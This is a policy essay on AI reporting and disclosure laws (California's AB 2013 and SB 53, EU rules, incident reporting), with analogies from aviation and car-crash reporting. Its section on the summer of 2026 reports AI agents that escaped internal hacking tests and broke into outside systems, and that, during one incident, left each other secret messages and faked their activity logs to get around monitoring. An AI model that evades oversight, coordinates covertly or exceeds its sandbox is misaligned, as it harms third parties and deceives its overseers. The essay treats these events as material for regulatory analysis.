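xAI made two further claims, which would threaten other AI laws less if they succeeded. The first relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may not take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to disclose some of it. The court said that disclosure could be a taking only for data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law explicitly promised confidentiality. At other times, Monsanto had no reason to expect secrecy.

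AB 2013 is easier to challenge on this point than a law that covers only future models, because a developer that assembled its data in 2022 could not have known that California would ask about it. But xAI must also show that a high-level summary reveals something valuable, and Sokhansanj observes that this becomes difficult if the state accepts summaries as general as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

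Drug makers recently lost on a similar claim. An Oregon law requires them to explain price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that this exception was a taking. It also classed the reports as commercial speech, because they contain economic information about particular products on the market, and upheld the requirement without choosing between the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests. The industry association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

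The tobacco companies had more success in 2002, when the federal appeals court in Boston found that a Massachusetts law was a taking. The law made them give the state the ingredients of each cigarette brand in order of weight, which the state could then publish. Such a list is much more specific than a statement that a dataset contains "publicly available web pages". SB 53 reduces the risk of a taking by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

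The other claim is that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague because it does not define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee requires laws to give people fair notice of what they must do. This claim is in tension with the trade-secrets claim, because a developer who cannot tell how much detail the law requires can hardly be sure that it requires disclosing secrets. The attorney general could weaken both claims by publishing guidance or an example of an adequate summary.

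### Facts and judgments in SB 53

No appeals court has yet ruled on SB 53's published frameworks and risk summaries. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. SB 53 requires both facts and judgments, so a court would probably have to sort its requirements the way the Ninth Circuit sorted the climate laws.

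The published framework is the easier part to defend. It describes company practices, such as how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and who can access the model's weights. These descriptions are similar to the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could make companies disclose. A challenger would reply that the framework must address "catastrophic risk" as California defines it, so the company has to discuss its product as something that might kill more than 50 people. The company can write that it considers the danger negligible, but a company covered by SB 261 could presumably have written the same about climate change, and the judges still blocked that law.

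The summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend because they mix facts with predictions. Suppose a laboratory tested whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The number of novices, the tasks and the success rate are facts about its own product. The conclusion that the model does not materially increase the risk of an attack is a prediction about what other people will do. In the Ninth Circuit's terms, the test results resemble Scope 1 disclosures and the conclusion resembles those required by SB 261.

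California would have some good replies. The prediction concerns the safety of something on sale, while the SB 261 reports concerned how the outside world affects a company's profits. Warnings that a product may be dangerous are among the oldest kinds of required disclosure. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to judge other people's speech, which was the main problem in *NetChoice*, although a developer might argue that a chatbot's answers are speech too.

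The quarterly summary of risks from models used inside the company has the weakest link to any sale, because nobody can buy the model. The state would probably have to base that link on investors, as it did in the climate case. If that argument failed, strict scrutiny would apply. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, so the case would depend on whether a less restrictive measure would work. California can estimate a refinery's emissions from industry averages, but it cannot estimate what an unreleased model can do, so it lacks one of the alternatives that defeated the Scope 3 requirement. Voluntary reporting is still an alternative, and several laboratories published frameworks before any law required them. The state would also need evidence that its reports reduce risk, but the law has been in force for less than a year, so the state cannot yet offer anything like the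 emissions studies.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by asking only for test methods and results. But they would lose the laboratory's explanation of why those results show the model is safe enough to release, and an official with no access to the model might need that explanation more than the results.

### Does it help to file in confidence?

The European cases on public registers suggest that a reporting duty is easier to defend if companies report only to the authority. Confidentiality helps less in the United States. In *NetChoice*, California argued that the First Amendment did not cover its child-risk reports because they went to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the state was still requiring companies to write the opinions in them.

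The judges relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The case concerned freedom of association, and the court applied a test between strict and intermediate scrutiny. The state had promised confidentiality but accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the filings online. It collected donor names from about 60,000 charities a year, yet the trial judge could not find "a single, concrete instance" in which having the names in advance had helped an investigation. A filing duty can therefore fail in an American court partly because officials do not use what they collect.

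Other judges have been more willing to accept reporting duties. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to giving the Securities and Exchange Commission details of its shareholdings that it wanted kept from the public. The court gave weight to the commission being the only audience. The holdings were also plain facts, unlike the opinions in *NetChoice*.

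Confidential filing has a drawback for the state as well. California defends AB 2013 as information for consumers, and it could not do that if only officials saw the summaries. A requirement to file confidential safety reports would have to be justified by public safety alone, and it is unclear whether courts would still treat the reports as commercial speech. *Stolfi* offers some support for doing so, because the judges looked mainly at the content of the drug-price reports, but the state published much of that information. Confidential filing makes it easier to show that the duty goes no further than necessary, since the company's critics and rivals never see the answers.

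A requirement to send factual incident reports in confidence to California's Office of Emergency Services would probably survive a compelled-speech challenge in most courts, but a requirement to write a confidential assessment of whether the company's models endanger humanity might not, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

That court's rulings do not bind judges in New York or Illinois, whose laws closely resemble California's. The appeals court that covers New York applied *Zauderer* in 2009 when it upheld calorie counts on restaurant menus, although the city's aim was to reduce obesity and not only to prevent deception. In 2006, the appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a state law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the sticker expressed an opinion and not a fact. Courts could therefore treat a developer's duty to publish the same framework as an ordinary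 product disclosure in one of the three states and as compelled opinion in another.

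## How can anyone tell whether a reported item is useful?

Judges ask whether a reporting duty can serve its aim, and US paperwork reviewers ask whether it has practical utility, but neither group measures how useful a report is. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to measure this.

Decision value is how much a piece of information could improve an authority's choices by changing them. An authority can assess this by listing the answers a report might contain and what it would do in response to each. If it would do the same thing in every case, the report has no decision value, however accurate it is. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised this kind of calculation in the 1960s, and health economists use it to choose which medical questions deserve more research. According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising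 research*, it works for any problem that can be stated as a decision under uncertainty.

### A safeguard that may be failing

Suppose a model has a safeguard that stops it from helping people make biological weapons, and there is a 10% chance that the safeguard is failing. The authority can order the laboratory to suspend the model while engineers check it. The suspension costs 20 units, counting lost business and officials' time. It averts 100 units of harm if the safeguard is failing and none if it is working.

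Without a report, suspending the model averts 10 units of harm on average (a 10% chance of failure times 100 units) and causes a loss of 20, so the authority does nothing. Suspension is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 20%.

A perfect report would show a working safeguard nine times out of ten, and the authority would do nothing, as it would have without the report. One time in ten it would reveal a failure, and the authority would spend 20 units to avert 100, a gain of 80. Perfect information is therefore worth 10% of 80, or 8 units. No real report on this safeguard can be worth more, so the authority shouldn't ask for one that costs more than 8 units to write and read.

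A more realistic report catches 80% of failures but also raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the safeguard is working. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. In 8% of cases the safeguard is failing and the report raises the alarm (80% of 10%).
2. In 9% of cases the safeguard is working and the report raises the alarm anyway (10% of 90%).
3. The authority therefore gets an alarm in 17% of cases, and about 47% of the alarms are real (8 out of 17).
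4. Since 47% is above 20%, the authority acts on every alarm. It averts 8 units of harm on average and spends 3.4 (17% of 20), so the report is worth 4.6.

If the false-alarm rate is 70%, the authority gets an alarm in 71% of cases, and only about 11% of those alarms are real. Officials already put the chance of failure at 10% before reading the report, so they learn almost nothing from an alarm and would be right to ignore it. The report is then worth nothing, even though it still catches 80% of failures. In this example, a report loses all its value once the false-alarm rate passes about 36%.

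Other changes can do as much damage. Each row below alters one thing about the report that was worth 4.6.

| Change | Value of the report |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Officials read only one report in four | 1.15 |
| The report arrives after half the harm has happened | 0.6 |
| The chance of failure is 1% to begin with | 0 |
| The chance of failure is 95% to begin with | 0 |

A report is of little use when failure is already very likely or very unlikely. At a 95% chance of failure, the authority should suspend the model whatever the report says, and at 1%, an alarm is much more likely to be a mistake than a real failure. *Rounding up the usual suspects*, an article on epidemiological research, similarly argues that medical studies are often most valuable when the hypothesis has a moderate chance of being true.

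Whether a reported item is useful depends partly on who receives it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs before it can use safety information: the ability to keep it secret, the expertise to understand it, the resources and legal power to respond, and independence. Even a perfect report has no value for decisions if the office receiving it has no legal power to respond and can't pass it to someone who does.

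A report's usefulness also depends on what the authority can do short of suspending a model. In the example, a report with a 40% false-alarm rate is useless if suspension is the only option, because only 18% of its alarms are real. Suppose officials could instead request information that settles the matter, at a cost of 8 units. Requesting it every time, without a report, would cost as much as it gained, but requesting it only after an alarm yields a net gain of about 2.9 units. A mediocre report can therefore be useful if officials use it to decide which companies to question.

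The numbers are invented, and nobody could supply reliable ones for a frontier model. The facts to look for in real reports are the same, and include how often a report is wrong, how late it arrives and what its reader has the power to do.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example contains a single decision, but a report about one safeguard may also shape a rule that covers every laboratory three years later. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) defends regular monitoring partly for this reason, arguing that the information would give governments early warning where the technology is changing fast and more influence over what gets measured. In principle an analyst could add future rules to the calculation as further decisions, but nobody can list them in advance.

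Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not deal with foundation models, and they blame poor information. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the basic facts were already public. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper almost a year before the Commission's first draft.

The calculation also treats the 10% chance of failure as fixed, although a company may behave better because it has to report. Suppose the duty makes the laboratory check its safeguard more often and the chance of failure drops to 6%. Expected harm falls by 4 units even if no official reads the report. Reading it then reduces expected harm by only about 2 more units, because there are fewer failures left to catch. Counting interventions would therefore make the duty look less useful even though it had reduced harm.

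Some evidence for this effect comes from mutual funds. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) summarises interviews by the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker with 20 people who write or oversee funds' disclosures. Few ordinary investors read a prospectus, as people in the industry know. But the funds' lawyers use it to rein in portfolio managers who stray from the published strategy, and updating it each year makes departments compare what they do with what they have told investors.

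Most of the interviewees work on disclosure for a living, so they had reason to think well of it. Lytton and Tucker also say that the effect depends on credible enforcement and the threat of lawsuits. Still, the mechanism could plausibly work in an AI laboratory. In California, a developer that breaks its published safety framework violates the law, so its safety team has a legal reason to object when a product manager wants to skip a required test.

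Without a duty to document hazards, a careful company may decide to keep no record of them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe hazards in emails, because an opposing lawyer may find the emails.

Unknown risks are the hardest to include because the calculation needs a complete list of possible answers, which decision analysts call a "small world" assumption. The LessWrong post *Value of Information* explains that the method works poorly when the difficult part is finding out what the options are. Similarly, a questionnaire about known dangers will have nowhere to record model behaviour that nobody imagined. This favours reports that also allow for unexpected events, including near misses, which Kolt and colleagues want developers to report along with actual harm.

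These benefits are real but easy to claim. An official can say that almost any report might one day help someone write a rule. So it is fair to ask who is drafting the rule, which conduct should change and how anyone would notice, or who on the staff would recognise a strange answer as important.

### Does making companies disclose things work?

The best-known critics of disclosure laws are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require someone, from mortgage lenders to dog breeders, to inform the public. After surveying the research on whether such laws help, they concluded in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that the laws generally fail. A disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them clearly, and people read, understand and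 use them.

Even a good form competes with all the others for people's attention. A US consumer agency designed a simpler mortgage disclosure that did well in experiments, but borrowers signing a real mortgage receive at least 50 forms. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare public attention to an overgrazed common, where each lawmaker takes a little and none considers the total. They think lawmakers can drop a failed disclosure rule without replacing it.

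They criticize a narrower practice than the title suggests. They define mandated disclosure as standard information that an expert party must give an inexpert one, so that the inexpert one can choose well. An AI developer's report to the AI Office instead goes to people whose job is to read it and who can ask questions afterwards. In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts of the Wharton School offers tax returns and large financial firms' reports to the Federal Reserve as counterexamples. Both go to an authority, so they show the limits of the critique more than they refute it.

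Some of the critique does apply to officials, who also have limited attention. If they receive a stream of false alarms, they will learn to ignore real ones, as in the 70% example. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that lawmakers who have required a disclosure may consider the problem solved and never write the harder rule.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) found mixed results across eight American disclosure systems. It rated three highly effective, including the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants have had to put in their windows since 1997. Clean restaurants earned more, dirty ones earned less, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. By contrast, publishing hospitals' medical errors had achieved little, because patients follow their doctor's advice and often have no real choice of hospital.

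*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) argues that disclosure works when people get the information as they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and when the company notices their reaction. It gives American layoff notices as an example of failure. Employers must announce large layoffs 60 days ahead, but they make the decision long before then, and workers and unions are unlikely to change it.

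Fung and his co-authors also write mainly about information for the public, but two of their cases involve regulators and are the most relevant to reporting duties.

American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Regulators consider these figures when a bank asks permission to merge, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. The data mattered because it informed a specific decision that the bank needed.

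An authority can use a reported figure even when it is a poor measure of the harm the authority wants to reduce. Since 1986 manufacturers have had to publish how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release. Home buyers and job seekers hardly used the figures, but environmental officials, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade and lacked reliable data, began using them immediately. Reported releases fell substantially over the next decade. Some of the fall came from changes in how companies estimated releases, and some companies switched to chemicals that were not necessarily safer. Weight is also a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of one chemical can be worse than a large amount of another. Fung and colleagues therefore called the system only moderately effective.

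### How much proof should lawmakers demand first?

Nobody can show that a reporting duty works before it exists, so lawmakers must decide how much evidence to ask for in advance. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new rules until regulators understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

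Casper and colleagues replied that waiting for proof before requiring reports can become circular, because without the reports lawmakers may never get the proof. Companies hold most of the evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process measures,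 including model registration, incident reports and records of computing power. They consider the burden light because leading laboratories had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list.

Within months the two camps had moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned after his veto, treated the inconclusive evidence as a reason for public transparency and reporting of harmful incidents. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that when experts disagree, policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

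A practical worry is that information collected without proof of its usefulness will pile up unread. Fung and colleagues describe how information from American companies traditionally "made a one-way trip to Washington or state capitals" and mostly stayed scattered in government files. California's collection of charity donors' names, which the Supreme Court struck down, had the same problem.

The argument about circularity shows that missing evidence is a poor reason to reject every reporting duty, but it cannot show that a particular report will produce evidence, and a report nobody reads produces very little. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this worry. They want authorities to see the documents unredacted and courts to compare one company's records with another's, so that somebody has a reason to read them.

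The argument also gets weaker with time. In February 2025, when Casper and colleagues wrote, hardly any of these duties applied to frontier developers. Those in the EU and California are now in force. It makes sense to ask for little proof of usefulness before starting a cheap collection and much more before continuing it, because by then officials should be able to name something they did with the answers.

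### Four grades of evidence

The reported items differ too much for a single judgment to cover them all, and nobody has the data to measure how useful each one is, but a rough grading is still possible.

| Grade | What an item needs to earn it |
|---|---|
| Acted on | An authority made a decision about AI safety that it probably would not have made without the item |
| Worked elsewhere | Regulators in another industry used similar information to good effect, under conditions that also exist in AI |
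| Untried | Someone can name the decision, the office with the power to make it and an answer that would change it, but no authority has used the item this way |
| No safety use | Nobody can name such a decision |

Writing a rule because of what the reports contained counts as acting on them, and so does a measured improvement in companies' conduct, like the fall in emissions that the Ninth Circuit accepted as evidence in the climate case. Receiving a report, thanking the company for it or quoting it in a speech does not count.

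A reporting requirement that worked in one industry may not work in another, because success often depends on conditions the other industry lacks. Bank regulators had huge numbers of comparable loans to examine and a merger to approve or refuse. The AI Office supervises a small number of frontier developers, who don't need its approval before selling a model.

The grades rank the evidence that a report is useful, not the importance of its subject. An untried report about a rare catastrophe could be worth more than one that officials use every week for small corrections. A single well-documented decision based on the untried report would raise its grade to "acted on".

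An item judged to have "no safety use" may still be useful for other purposes. A summary of training data can help copyright holders, and an electricity figure can help a grid operator plan. Lawmakers may have good reasons to require both, but they should then defend the requirements as copyright or energy policy and have the information sent to an office that deals with those subjects.

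## Do incident reports change what regulators do?

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority about something that went wrong with one of the developer's models. Incident reports are more obviously useful than the other items developers report, because a single one can give officials a reason to act the same day. In the summer of 2026, models from at least three laboratories broke into other organisations' systems, and authorities in California and Brussels responded. But the authorities seem to have learned of the break-ins from public statements, and none has said that it received a legally required report.

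### From the event to the follow-up

An incident-reporting rule has to settle which events count, how soon the company must report, who receives the report and what happens next.

California's SB 53 specifies little about what happens after a developer reports an incident (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

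California's Office of Emergency Services must review every developer's report, and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The section on incident reports gives the office no power to question the developer or order a repair. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The public can file reports through the same portal, but the office can choose whether to review those.

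The European follow-up is much more demanding. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that signed the Code of Practice must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. They must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. They must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents.

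| Rule | What counts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of event, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
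| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline, because a deadline applies only to events that meet the definition, though deadlines get most of the attention. Some awkward cases show how much the definitions differ.

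| Event | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries to leave its test environment and the barrier holds | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| A model under test breaks into another company and does less than $1 billion of damage | Not reportable unless someone is hurt or the model deceived its developer | Reportable if the breach is serious and the Act covers tests |
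| A model falsifies its logs during routine work for its developer | Reportable if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Reportable only if serious harm follows |
| A model falsifies its logs in a test built to provoke deception | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Not reportable | Reportable if the advice led to the death |

Neither system collects near misses, except that the state laws cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The developer decides whether the deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and if the developer decides it doesn't, the state has no report to check.

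It is sensible to exclude tests designed to provoke deception from reporting. Laboratories run such tests all the time, and without the exclusion the most careful laboratory would file the most reports. But deception that turns up during a test with another purpose, such as measuring hacking ability, could still count.

### The summer of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an unknown but sophisticated agent had hacked its servers, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

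Later that month OpenAI said that its models had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. It called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Because Sol had been released, any defence based on the AI Act's research exemption is weaker, at least for that model.

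Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, and by 9 September it had described four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment. Meta disclosed a similar case in August.

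California did not require any of these disclosures. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 also did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The May incident became public only when Reuters reported it.

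Snow may have been right given what he knew, but later evidence made the case less clear. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the OpenAI incident. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. That looks much like a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, during a test meant to measure something else. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The office has not publicly explained how it would apply that phrase to the faked logs.

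In Europe, the five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches starts when a company learns that its model was involved. For OpenAI, it would have started when the company connected the attack to its tests, if the Act covers testing at all. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed an incident report. In November it was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been, so any reports it had received must have left out a lot.

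### What the authorities did with the news

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records but received little. On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure use AI to detect and respond to cyberattacks. The state had probably been planning it before July, because governments rarely design such a programme in three weeks.

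The stronger example came in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the order to alarm over the incidents. The order revived the "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In November the state published next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by early December Newsom was planning another order, to let agencies start work on AI safety laws before the legislature passes them.

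Newsom had rejected the kill switch partly because he wanted regulation to be based on evidence. Two years later, he had some evidence from incidents, and he changed his position. This is one of the clearest cases of incident information changing a decision about AI safety.

The information was disclosed voluntarily, though, and it reached him through the press. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI may have had little choice about going public once it knew its models were responsible. The German incident suggests that the public can learn of an incident much later when the victim doesn't make an announcement that draws attention. It happened in May, and the public heard about it months later.

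The voluntary account also had gaps. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The European Code requires a final report to cover roughly these subjects. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job, but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

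### Nobody has published a count

California has not published the number of incident reports it has received. Its first summary is due on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the state's tracking page for reports agencies must submit to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The AI Office has not published a total either.

The true number in California may be zero. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". An outsider can't tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing serious has happened or that companies haven't reported it.

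The January summary may not settle this. SB 53 requires it to be anonymous and aggregated, and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to omit most details that would identify an incident. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025).

This secrecy keeps information from other developers as well as the public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents within days of OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI's account led other laboratories to check their own tests. A confidential report to California would not have had that effect unless officials had warned other developers. The law lets the office share reports with other government bodies, but it doesn't mention warning developers.

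### Widening the definition

OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

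The word "could" would bring in some near misses, which would improve on the current text. But the proposal requires a threat to somebody's confidential information, so it might not cover agents that take over a public website, delete a company's files or escape onto the internet without attacking anyone. The company that had just suffered the most embarrassing incident wrote the proposal, and its wording matches that incident fairly closely.

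Lawmakers had a broader definition available. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls. New York's legislature passed a very similar list in the original RAISE Act, but later amendments removed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the bill's text supports his claim. OpenAI's main defence would have been that the hack did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass harm. That is hard to argue because OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented.

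A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but the only definitions it must review are those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not the definition of a critical safety incident.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. It would have the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report, and the department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. California's SB 53 would let the state accept compliance with a federal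 reporting rule in place of a state report, if such a rule took effect and was at least as strict.

The obvious objection to a wider definition is that it would lead to over-reporting. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. If every such attempt counted as an incident, a laboratory might file hundreds of reports a week, and regulators could miss the important one. The Office of Emergency Services makes a milder version of this point, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

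The objection is strongest against a rule with a legal deadline and a fine attached to every event. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make. They also want the state to make sure that enough gets reported. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one person who has thought about both problems.

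### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The United States has collected reports of aviation near misses for half a century. On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

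The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over handling the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and identifying details before sharing anything, and FAA rules forbid using the reports to punish the people who filed them.

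A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send roughly 100,000 reports a year and have sent around two million since 1976. NASA's analysts screen all of them, pick out the urgent hazards and send alerts to whoever can act, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. They have issued several thousand alerts. Well under one report in a hundred leads to an alert, but the system is still worth running because screening a report costs little and a missed hazard can lead to the loss of an aircraft.

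Nobody can say how many crashes the aviation reporting system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons in the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people file them partly to protect themselves. The system does show that a large volume of minor reports is manageable if expert readers have time to sort them.

Two features would be difficult to copy for AI. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would often fail to hide its identity. Pilots also report to protect their own licences, whereas SB 53 puts the duty on companies. Laboratory staff and outside evaluators are in a similar position to pilots. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it gives evaluation providers no protection against retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

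The split between NASA, which collects reports, and the FAA, which enforces the rules, is easier to copy, but the states have done the opposite. Illinois sends incident reports to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency, and California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, may share the reports filed there. A company's lawyers will read every draft with a lawsuit in mind. The exemption from records requests does little to change this, because it alone does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in court.

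### Crash reports from automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving self-driving cars or cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. Companies had to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag, within a day of learning of them.

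The first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving self-driving cars. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392, partly because it had so many cars with such systems on the road and partly because it could learn of crashes through the cars' data connections. Other manufacturers often heard of a crash only if a customer complained. Reports from AI laboratories would have the same distortion, since the laboratory with the best monitoring would find the most incidents and look the most dangerous.

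NHTSA did use the reports. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, covering about 2.4 million cars, after identifying four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Those four reports had decision value because they were enough to justify a closer look, and the agency had the power to demand data and press for a recall.

The crash-reporting order's contribution to recalls is harder to establish. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on driver attention in its Autopilot system. The recall followed an investigation of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, which NHTSA had opened in August 2021, partly because of crashes that predated the order. The crash reports added evidence, but the agency might well have reached the same result without them.

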